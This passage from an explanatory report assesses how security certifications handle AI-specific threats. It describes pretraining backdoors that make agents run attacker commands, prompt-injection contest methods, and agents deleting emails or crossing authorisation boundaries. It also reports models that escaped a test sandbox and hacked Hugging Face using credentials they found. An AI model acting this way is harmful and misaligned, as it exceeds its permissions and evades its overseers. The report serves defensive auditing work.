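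RAND also treats a failed control more strictly than an accountant does. If one of Brindle's controls fails in a SOC 2 examination, the accountant considers whether another control made up for it. RAND expects developers at SL3 and above to maintain independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they count the whole system's security as failed. This rule would be harsh for an ordinary company, but it is reasonable against attackers who probably have tools the defender has never seen.

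The general frameworks do cover theft over a network to some extent. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked its network-traffic indicator to a set of NIST controls that includes SC-7(10), under which an organisation prevents exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of information) and tests whether it can happen. The control applies to any information, so an assessor could reasonably use it to ask how Brindle protects the weights on its government servers. SL4 includes a similar test, in which software placed beside the weights keeps trying to copy itself out and contact the internet.

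FedRAMP is meant to protect federal data, so a provider could run its exfiltration test with a small file of invented agency records. Blocking that file would not show whether anyone would notice a terabyte leaving in small pieces through a permitted connection.

RAND's security levels draw partly on government standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a standard for contractors that hold sensitive government information. SL4 includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, without requiring the certification, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret compartmented intelligence. The FedRAMP High controls are one of about 40 items that SL4 adds to the lower levels, so a buyer can't assume that a system with FedRAMP High certification meets SL4.

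A certification covers one environment, but a thief can target any copy of the model. If Brindle protects its government servers at SL4 and its research cluster at SL2, and both hold the same model, the model has only SL2 protection. Whether the weight store is in scope therefore matters even to a customer who uses only the certified environment.

### Where the leading developers stand

People now often use the scale to describe developers' security, but most of these descriptions are estimates. In a talk on FAR.AI's website, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She noted that no public source confirmed this.

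On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

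Both companies hold SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certificates for their commercial services. If the assessments are right, a developer can hold both and still be unable to stop states, or even some criminal groups and insiders. This doesn't make the audits wrong, because neither scheme requires the auditor to determine which attackers the company could stop.

Anthropic's own statements largely agree with the outside assessments. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. It did not specify which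 classes of attacker those layers should stop, so outsiders can't test the claim.

In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. The standard was meant to protect the company's more capable models against most attackers. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. This led to a public argument about whether the definition covered staff at Anthropic's cloud partners. Critics read it as including anyone there who could reach the machines, which would mean the standard did not have to stop a large group of possible thieves. On the other reading, staff who can touch a machine but have no permission to open the weights are ordinary attackers, and the standard has to stop them. Brindle would face the same question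 about the technicians at its second hosting company and should answer it explicitly.

Developers have begun to accept some disruption in exchange for better protection. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the assessments. The report also notes that the Financial Times account gives no indication that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

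Work on SL5 is at an earlier stage. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, a group that is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies can adopt. RAND's outline for SL5 includes tamper-proof devices that would hold the weights, answer prompts and permit limited training, but could never output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

### Copying a model through its public interface

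An imitator can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer gives prompts to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely use this method to make smaller versions of their own models. Distilling a competitor's model produces an imitation at a fraction of what the original cost to develop.

Limits on outgoing data barely affect distillation. If an imitator collects a million answers from Brindle's API at 4,000 bytes each, the total is 4 gigabytes, or 0.4% of the size of a one-terabyte model. Access controls don't help either, because the imitator is a paying customer with a valid account. An accountant who tests whether only authorised customers can use the API will find that the control worked.

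RAND distinguishes distillation from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from the model's answers. Extraction is slower, and RAND estimates that limiting each set of credentials to 100 tokens per second would probably make it take months. RAND's SL3 measures against both include monitoring for unusual patterns across all accounts as well as within each one. Brindle would need to monitor across accounts if the imitator spread the million prompts over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, because each account would send only ten prompts a day. Brindle's promise to delete prompts after 30 days also makes such a campaign harder to find, since Brindle would never hold more than 300 prompts from any one account.

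This has already become a dispute between companies and governments. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the report names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers Anthropic accuses of copying. China has publicly rejected such accusations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts. Brindle can't detect this by monitoring its API, because the original conversations were genuine.

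Brindle could write controls for detecting suspicious patterns and suspending accounts, and an accountant could test them, but no certification requires them. An imitation usually falls short of the original, and Brindle can limit further copying by closing accounts, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets the complete model at once.

### Should a general certificate require protection against states?

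*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that AI developers still operate like commercial technology companies when they should be treated as strategic national assets. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, so a developer that waits until its models are dangerous will protect them too late. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

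General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own needs. RAND finds this reasonable where a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem where the public shares the harm. For example, Brindle and Tallow could both earn an ISO 27001 certificate for protecting similar checkpoints, even though one company's checkpoint has 12 readers and the other's has 80.

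The opposing case is that a requirement no company can meet gives customers no way to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Testing it would also be difficult, because private auditors generally lack the US government's classified information about what foreign states can do. RAND expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach SL5. As with ISO 27001's risk criteria, one fixed requirement would not suit every kind of company.

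Voluntary standards also leave out developers that choose not to adopt them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security compliance regimes and compared several options for AI. It concluded that mandatory government standards offered the best chance of defending against states, at the highest cost to industry. Extending FedRAMP to AI developers would impose a smaller burden, but it would bind only those that chose to sell to the government, and very strict rules might deter them from doing so. The problem is greater with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, because a company can usually choose whether to include its training cluster in the assessment.

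A general certificate shouldn't require protection against state attackers, but it is fair to ask about that protection when a developer's model could endanger the public if stolen. The developer should say which copies of the weights it protects, which class of attacker the protection is designed to stop, and who tested that claim. Brindle could answer all three in a few sentences, even if the answer for its research cluster were SL2.

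## Attacks through data, prompts and agents that the frameworks barely address

A competitor that copies Brindle's model through the API breaks no access rule, because it is a paying customer. Other threats also get around Brindle's access rules. Someone can publish text that Brindle later trains on, or send an email that its agent later reads. A model can repeat personal data from its training data, and an agent can misuse permissions that Brindle deliberately gave it.

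SOC 2's criteria, ISO 27001's Annex A and FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators don't name any of these threats, so an assessor must use the nearest general control. As with the ordinary controls, only the links in the last column come from FedRAMP, and the other matches are based on subject.

| Threat | SOC 2 criterion | ISO 27001 Annex A | NIST SP 800-53 control; FedRAMP indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
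| Poisoned training data | CC3.2, CC9.2 | 5.21 | SI-7, SR-3; Validating Resource Integrity, Mitigating Supply Chain Risk |
| Prompt injection | CC6.1, PI1.2 | 8.3, 8.26 | SI-10, AC-6; Minimizing Attack Surface, Ensuring Least Privilege |
| Memorised data | C1.2, P4.3 | 5.34, 8.10 | SI-12 (3), SI-18 (4); Removing Unwanted Data |
| Agents with real credentials | CC6.2, CC6.3 | 5.16, 5.18 | AC-2, AC-6; Authorizing Just-in-Time, Securing Non-User Authentication |

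### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Language models first learn from enormous amounts of public web text, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can add to that text, and poisoning means planting documents in it that teach a model something the attacker wants. The most worrying result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input and then does what the attacker planned.

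*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger at every size tested, while 100 were not. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison. However, gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and the team measured it before the further training that turns a model into a product.

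Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned (roughly half a million documents). They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted command would download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

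When the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of their responses. They also did as well as clean models on general benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against the clean models' 58.3% at the largest size.

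These models are tiny by commercial standards, and the attack weakened sharply with less poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. But the attack's success rate rose with model size in every configuration, so there is little reason to expect larger models to be safer.

Brindle's existing controls would probably miss such an attack. Integrity controls check that a file has not changed since somebody approved it, but a poisoned web page is already harmful when Brindle downloads it. Supplier controls rely on contracts, questionnaires and audit reports, and Brindle has none of these from the millions of people who wrote the pages in a web crawl. FedRAMP's indicator on third-party software does not cover web pages, because they are not software. The model would appear capable and well behaved in Brindle's tests before release, because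 an assessor who picks prompts at random is very unlikely to include the trigger.

An assessor could still fail Brindle for having no process. If the training cluster is within the ISO 27001 scope and Brindle never considered how its training data might lose integrity, that is a nonconformity. FedRAMP requires providers to identify, review and mitigate supply chain risks, so a provider that cannot say where its training data came from would struggle to meet that requirement if the assessor accepted that the data was in scope. A SOC 2 accountant has weaker grounds unless the poisoning threatens a promise to API customers. None of the three assessors could reasonably fail Brindle for a backdoor that it looked for and didn't find.

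Hu and colleagues think controlling what the agent does is more practical than cleaning the data. They suggest isolating agents, limiting their privileges, and screening risky commands or asking for approval before running them. An assessor can test all of these controls without knowing whether anyone poisoned the model. For example, the assessor could have one of Brindle's coding agents try to download and run an unknown but harmless program, and check that a control outside the model stops it.

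### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

A language model receives its instructions and the content it processes as one stream of text. Suppose a customer asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails contains text telling it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The model may treat that text as a request and carry it out, which is known as prompt injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that measured this vulnerability. In 41 scenarios, contestants controlled one piece of the material that an agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. To win, they generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, they had to make the agent mark an email about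 a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

These rates are higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve per attempt, because the contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But an attacker can send many emails. If each email independently had a 0.5% chance of working, 200 emails would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

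Both models and attacks have improved since then. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then tried an automated attacker that could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios, while the three open-weight models each did so in one. The team had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so those figures are for the models alone.

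Input validation, the control that seems most relevant, does little against prompt injection. A web form can reject anything in its date field that isn't a date, and a well-written database query keeps the user's text separate from the command. But an email can legitimately contain any sentence, including an instruction to pay an invoice, so software has no format to check it against.

Access control doesn't catch the attack either. The attacker never logs in, and the agent's account has permission to forward mail, so the log shows an authorised account taking an authorised action.

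An assessor has grounds to fail Brindle if the agent has access it doesn't need, such as permission to send mail when its only job is to summarise it. The most useful test assumes that the injection works. The assessor plants a harmless instruction in a test account, makes sure the agent tries to follow it, and checks whether a missing permission or a confirmation request to the user blocks the action. That result will still apply after the next model release, whereas a measured rate of resistance to injection may not.

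None of the frameworks limits how often a model may obey injected instructions. A developer whose model obeys 8.5% of them can pass as easily as one whose model obeys 0.5%, unless the developer has promised its customers a figure. An ISO 27001 auditor could still object to a risk register that omits injection.

### Personal and confidential data that a model has memorised

Models memorise some, but far from all, of their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard way to measure this. The tester takes 100 tokens of text that the model trained on, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fairly simple attacks caused earlier versions of ChatGPT to output passages of training text.

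A fact about a person is harder to test for because it can be worded in many ways. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) measured how strongly 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters associated such facts with 200 individuals. For a birthplace, for example, the method compares the probability the model gives to the true answer with the probabilities it gives to false ones, across several phrasings of the question. Memorisation increased with the size of the model and with the person's presence on the web.

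The kinds of facts came from Wikidata, a public database, so the study doesn't show that models reveal secrets. A model may also guess someone's nationality from their name. But an auditor with access to a model's probabilities can use the method to look for data about one person that a search of Brindle's databases would never find.

Deletion controls are written for information stored in a place where someone can erase it. Annex A's control on deletion covers information in any storage medium, but whether a model's weights count as one is debatable. FedRAMP's indicator requires a provider to remove unwanted federal customer data promptly when an agency asks, including from backups where appropriate, but does not mention trained models. If Brindle trained a model on a document that an agency had uploaded by mistake, the dependable remedy would be to return to a checkpoint saved before that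 training, and Brindle might lose months of work.

Researchers are developing "unlearning", which tries to remove particular data from a finished model without retraining it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes a way for auditors to check how much of that data remains, with European privacy law's deletion rights in mind. Its experiments used public benchmarks and synthetic data, so an assessor shouldn't yet accept unlearning as equivalent to deletion.

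For now, the strongest control is to keep the data out of training. OpenAI says it does not train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise customers' inputs or outputs. If a developer breaks such a promise, as Brindle would by training on API prompts, the accountant can report an exception without testing the model.

For the consumer chatbot, the answer depends on how Brindle words its privacy notice. Suppose the accountant covers the privacy category, and the notice promises to erase all of a user's personal data within 30 days of a request. Brindle cannot support that promise if it trained on the user's conversations. The same practice may pass if the notice explains that deletion doesn't affect models already trained.

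People whose data Brindle collected from the web have no contract with it. An ISO 27001 auditor can ask how Brindle identifies its duties under privacy law and how it handles requests from these people. The auditor checks the procedure but does not decide what the law requires of a model.

Brindle could give an assessor better evidence by adding 500 invented people with invented account numbers to a dataset before training, then trying to make the trained model complete those records. If Brindle recovers 40 of them, the model memorises records of that kind, and Brindle should assume it has memorised real ones too. No framework requires such a test.

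### Agents that act with real credentials

An agent can cause trouble without an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already deleted some of the emails. Nothing important is lost, and her account allowed the deletions, but she hadn't asked for them.

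The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which agents overstepped in this way, and built 286 tasks from them. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks for agents. The agent exceeded its authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in another. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

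Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than in response to malicious instructions planted in their environment (23.5% against 17.6%), so a defence against prompt injection would leave much of the overstepping unaddressed. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is a correlation, but it gives some support to requiring confirmation.

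The overall rate does not measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the tasks came from known failures and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden action available. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an even harsher test, in which every task offered a tempting shortcut that the agent had no authority to take. Across 25,207 runs with 13 models, the most capable models crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of their runs. Yet for 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without crossing any boundary, so the violations were mostly avoidable.

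In account management, a company checks that somebody approved each account and that its holder still needs it, and removes the account when they no longer do. This works for employees, who understand roughly what their job allows, and for fixed programs, because a reviewer who knows a program and its permissions can predict what it will do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent fits neither pattern. It chooses its actions while running, based on inputs that its developer never saw, and it can pass work to other agents. When companies treat agents as service accounts, the agents also tend to have the usual faults of those accounts, such as permanent permissions that nobody reviews.

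An assessor has firmer grounds to fail a developer on this threat than on the other three. FedRAMP's indicator on just-in-time access covers programs as well as people, so an agent with permanent administrator rights is a clear problem. Agents that can change a system in scope would also fail under any of the three schemes if they share a password, or if they act under an employee's name and their actions can't be distinguished from the employee's in the log.

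Recent proposals describe controls for agents that assessors could check for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for each agent to have its own verifiable identity, with non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out only the operations the user has authorized, so the agent never sees a reusable password.

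At Brindle, the assessor could run three tests using existing audit methods. The first is to pick 20 changes that coding agents made and ask who authorised each one. The second is to cancel an engineer's access while an agent is working on that engineer's behalf and see how long the agent can continue. The third is to have an agent hand a task to another agent and check that the second gets no more access than the first.

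However, none of them cover what the agent does within its permissions. If Brindle lets an agent delete mail and the agent deletes mail the user wanted to keep, the access controls still worked. The assessor could report a failure only if Brindle had promised something more, such as that its agents always ask before deleting.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into systems at Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was the main driver, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both had reduced safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI, no customer data was affected.

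The models were looking for answers to the test. They exploited software flaws and used login credentials they found along the way, including some left exposed on the internet. A review of Brindle's accounts would not cover such credentials, because nobody had issued them to an agent.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise what was happening. An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. The agents regained internet access on July 8, and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the intrusion came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. An assessor should therefore check whether Brindle's monitoring covers agents under test, and who is told when one behaves oddly.

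A further disclosure in September was that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website, according to DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026). Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might break into government systems unintentionally.

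### GPT-5.6 in government service

By then, federal employees were using GPT-5.6. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* reported that the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, had become available through ChatGPT Enterprise weeks after one of them was involved in the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson and an unnamed source said the product's existing FedRAMP authorization covered the models. OpenAI had announced that authorization in April, when the service offered GPT-5.5.

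The order of events depends on which date one counts from. The spokesperson said federal customers got the models one day after the public release on July 9. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent recovered Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and the break-in followed over the next few days. The unnamed source said the Department of Health and Human Services received the models in late July. OpenAI had probably disclosed its involvement by then.

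The source explained that the certification applies to the cloud service, which fits FedRAMP's rule that a new model normally needs only a notice afterwards. The government reviewed GPT-5.6 separately for its public release. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) cites an Axios report that the Trump administration approved a broad launch after additional testing and meetings with OpenAI.

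FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, spoke about the incident at a conference on July 23. MeriTalk's *Hugging Face Hack Signals New Cyber Reality, FedRAMP Director Says* quotes him as saying that "our world kind of unequivocally changed" that week. He also criticised companies that say they lack the resources to fix known, internet-exposed flaws quickly, and said he did not want them in the FedRAMP Marketplace. He added that compliance is how a provider assures FedRAMP that it does this work, and that compliance will not succeed unless the business is motivated to do the work on its own. His criticism was about general attitudes to security, and neither news report has him objecting to GPT-5.6 in government service.

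Access has since widened. GSA announced a 50% discount on token use across ChatGPT models, including in FedRAMP-authorized environments, under an agreement that runs until the end of 2028.

### Do general duties already cover these threats?

The frameworks can be read as already covering all four threats, because they require companies to assess their risks whatever the cause. They can also adapt without mentioning AI. For example, FedRAMP's October 2026 revision linked NIST's input validation control to the network-traffic indicator, and its risk assessment control to both supply chain indicators.

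The research supports this reading. Most of the defences that researchers recommend against backdoors, prompt injections and agents that exceed their authority are controls that assessors have tested for years, such as isolation, least privilege and human approval of risky actions. A company that applies them strictly to its agents will limit the damage from all three.

On the other reading, the company chooses whether to cover a threat that isn't named in any test. An ISO 27001 risk register, for example, can omit hidden instructions as a cause of leaked files. A company also cannot rely on noticing a new kind of threat when it appears. People at OpenAI who work on these models every day saw agents behaving in unauthorised ways about eight weeks before the company understood that it had a serious security incident.

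The evidence favours the first reading for agents' credentials, where the existing wording already gives an assessor something to enforce. It favours the second for poisoning and memorisation, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents passed every test that did not include the trigger, and data can stay in a model even when deletion controls work perfectly. Prompt injection falls in between, because an assessor can enforce limits on what a deceived agent can do but not on how easily someone can deceive it.

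Requiring a particular test would not be enough either. Kurakin and colleagues report that the standard sets of fixed injection attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. That autumn, other researchers let the attacker adapt to each defence, which raised the success rate against twelve published defences from nearly zero to over 90%. A certification that required the fixed tests would have passed models that were still easy to attack. A rule that specifies the threat and requires a capable attacker to make a fresh attempt would work better over time, although it would cost more and two assessors might get different results.

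## Checking whether a report or certificate can be relied on

None of the frameworks requires a fresh attack on the model by a capable opponent, so customers have to find out from the documents what an assessor did test, and how carefully. Suppose an insurer wants to send medical claims to the business API of Brindle, the invented developer. In December 2026, Brindle sends the insurer its latest SOC 2 report, with these entries among its many pages:

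| Part of the report | Extract |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Harrow Pine LLP, certified public accountants |
| Opinion | Type II, unqualified, for security and confidentiality |
| System | The business API, with its serving machines and release process; not the chatbot, the government environment or the training cluster |
| Period | July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 |
| Suppliers | Main cloud host, carved out |
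| Customers' duties | Send a separate cache key for each end customer; cancel the API keys of former staff |
| Control | Every quarter, the serving team's manager reviews all administrator accounts on the production model servers |
| Test and result | The accountant inspected the reviews of September 2025 and March 2026. Exception: the March review omitted 9 of 71 accounts, all belonging to coding agents |
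| Management's reply | "The omitted accounts belong to automated tools. Management added them to the review in June 2026." |

### Reading the report in order

The insurer should first confirm that Harrow Pine holds a licence and issued this report. SOC 2 Auditors, an anonymous advice website, recommends looking up the firm's state licence through the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy. The insurer should also check whether the firm has been suspended and whether it is enrolled in peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of its work. To guard against a forged or altered report, the insurer can call the firm on a number found independently. The insurer can check an ISO 27001 certificate in IAF CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates, and a FedRAMP listing in the FedRAMP Marketplace.

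Next, the insurer compares the system in the report with the product in its draft contract. Here they match, but they would not if Brindle's salesperson had offered a team edition of the chatbot, even one that ran the same model on the same machines.

The report's period ended more than five months ago. Brindle covers the time since then with a gap letter, in which its management states that the controls have not materially changed. The letter is weak evidence because the accountant does not test it, and because a developer can replace its model twice in five months without changing any controls. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking about new infrastructure, new vendors and a new security team. The insurer should also ask about new models and agents, and when the next report is due.

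The opinion is unqualified, but the 9 missed accounts out of 71 may point to a wider problem. All nine belonged to agents, and the most likely explanation is that the manager worked from a staff list, which does not include agents. If so, every other control that uses the same list has the same gap. For example, the accountant might have tested whether Brindle promptly cancels access for everyone who leaves, and found no exception only because that sample also came from the staff list.

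Management's reply covers future reviews, but not whether the agents needed administrator rights or what they did with them. If Brindle created the accounts just after the September review, they could have gone about nine months without a review. The insurer should ask when Brindle created them, which other controls use the list, and whether anyone has examined the accounts' activity. With good logs, Brindle could answer in an afternoon, and a vague answer would worry the insurer more than the exception itself.

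A report with no exceptions isn't necessarily more reassuring than one with some, since an accountant who does little testing will find few exceptions. Mondaq makes a similar point about a series of reports in which dozens of companies had no security incidents.

Because Brindle's report carves out the cloud host, it gives the insurer no evidence about the host's own controls. The insurer should get the host's SOC 2 report and check that it covers the same period as Brindle's and the data centres Brindle uses. The insurer also has to perform the duties that Brindle's report leaves to customers, such as sending a separate cache key for each client, because the accountant assumed these would be done.

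Finally, the insurer searches the list of tests for anything specific to models. Suppose Harrow Pine tested who could reach the model servers and whether managers approved each release, but not whether the API keeps customers' data separate in batches and caches, or how the model responds to instructions hidden in a claim form. The insurer can test the separation itself using two of its own accounts, and test the model's response to hidden instructions using a few doctored forms.

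An ISO 27001 certificate is too short to read this way. A customer who has only a certificate should ask for the Statement of Applicability and for any major nonconformities from the latest audit, though the company may decline to share them.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Even a careful reader depends on the accountant's honesty and effort, and Brindle chose and paid the accountant. Brindle wants a clean opinion quickly and cheaply, and it can hire another firm next year if this one asks awkward questions. Companies also hire their own ISO 27001 certification bodies and FedRAMP assessors, although FedRAMP reviews the resulting package on the government's behalf.

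This arrangement would be hard to change, because if every customer hired its own accountant, Brindle would have to undergo hundreds of audits, the problem SOC 2 was meant to solve. Accountants also have reasons to be strict. They can lose their licences, and a firm with many independent clients can afford to lose a client over a disagreement.

Compliance platforms weaken that last restraint. They sell software that gathers audit evidence, and many also introduce their customers to an accounting firm. Suppose a firm charges $8,000 for a report and gets 200 clients a year from one platform. It risks $8,000 by offending a client and $1.6 million a year by offending the platform. Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* argues that a platform should not decide who audits its customers. Boulay is an accounting firm that advertises its independence from such platforms,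 so it has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound. The insurer can reasonably ask Brindle how it found Harrow Pine.

Competition on speed adds to the pressure. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how examinations used to be slow and expensive until new entrants to the market promised to do months of work in less time. Some of that saving is legitimate, since software can collect access records much faster than a person can, but software can't shorten the time an accountant needs to understand an unfamiliar system.

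### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up whose customers included several AI companies, sold such a platform. In the March 2026 post *Delve*, an anonymous employee of one customer, writing as DeepDelver (2026), accused the company of selling fake compliance. The employee drew on their own experience of the product and on audit reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

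DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that pliant audit firms then signed them. The post also alleges that the platform offered customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened and the same ten risks for every company. DeepDelver says that a new customer could publish a web page full of security measures before doing any work, and that more than half of the measures on its own page never existed.

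According to Development Corporate, 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports (99.8%) contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors. This is the most widely repeated figure about the leak.

Delve denied the allegations. TechInformed reported that Delve said on March 20 that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Inc. reported that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Four days after its first response, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Three AI companies, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced moves to rival platforms. Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that the allegations were unproven.

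The 99.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The criteria are the same for everyone and accountants reuse standard wording, so any two honest reports share many sentences. Shared grammatical errors point to a common template, but they don't show who tested the controls, or whether anyone did. Dated drafts would be much stronger evidence if they showed that a test result was written before the customer had supplied the evidence for it, because a standard template could not explain that.

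DeepDelver also says Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the entire $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour.

DeepDelver acknowledges that the customer's staff adopted Delve's standard policies knowing that they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. A company's management signs the assertion in a SOC 2 examination, so the company can't put all the blame on a platform like Delve. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

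### How the AICPA changed its instructions to peer reviewers

The AICPA was already worried about hurried SOC 2 work before DeepDelver's post. Its magazine had published an article in February on promises of "fast and easy" reports. In May 2026 the AICPA sent peer reviewers an alert about the risk that a firm's SOC 2 examinations are all alike. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the alert and does not mention Delve.

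The alert warns that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers should ask how the firm uses outside platforms, whether it finishes its examinations in a plausible time, and whether it adapts them to each client. If the answers suggest higher risk, the reviewer may select several examinations, often about five, led by different partners, and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not respond to each client's risks, the work is "nonconforming", meaning it materially breaches professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality management or submit finished work to an outside reviewer.

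In response to Delve's point about templates, standard wording is acceptable, but a company with five employees and one with 500 should not have the same risks and sample sizes.

Comparing five files works well against a firm that copies most of its work, but usually misses a firm that copies only a little. The reviewer needs at least two copied examinations to notice the resemblance. If a firm copied half of its examinations, five picked at random would include at least two copies about 81% of the time. If it copied one in ten, that would happen only about 8% of the time.

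From June 1, AICPA staff planned to identify scheduled peer reviews of firms that perform SOC 2 examinations and contact the review team leaders early. A separate programme continues to give these reviews extra scrutiny by having an expert check the peer reviewer's conclusions.

Peer review is too slow to protect someone who already has a doubtful report, because a firm undergoes it only about every three years and the report may be well out of date before anyone inspects the work behind it. But the insurer can use the results of Harrow Pine's last review. SOC 2 Auditors explains that the peer review file gives the date and the opinion (pass, pass with deficiency, or fail), and that a separate scope letter shows whether the reviewers examined any SOC work. Many files are easy to find, and the insurer can ask for a copy if Harrow Pine's is not public. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the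 Auditors?*, collected 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 work. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, another compliance platform.

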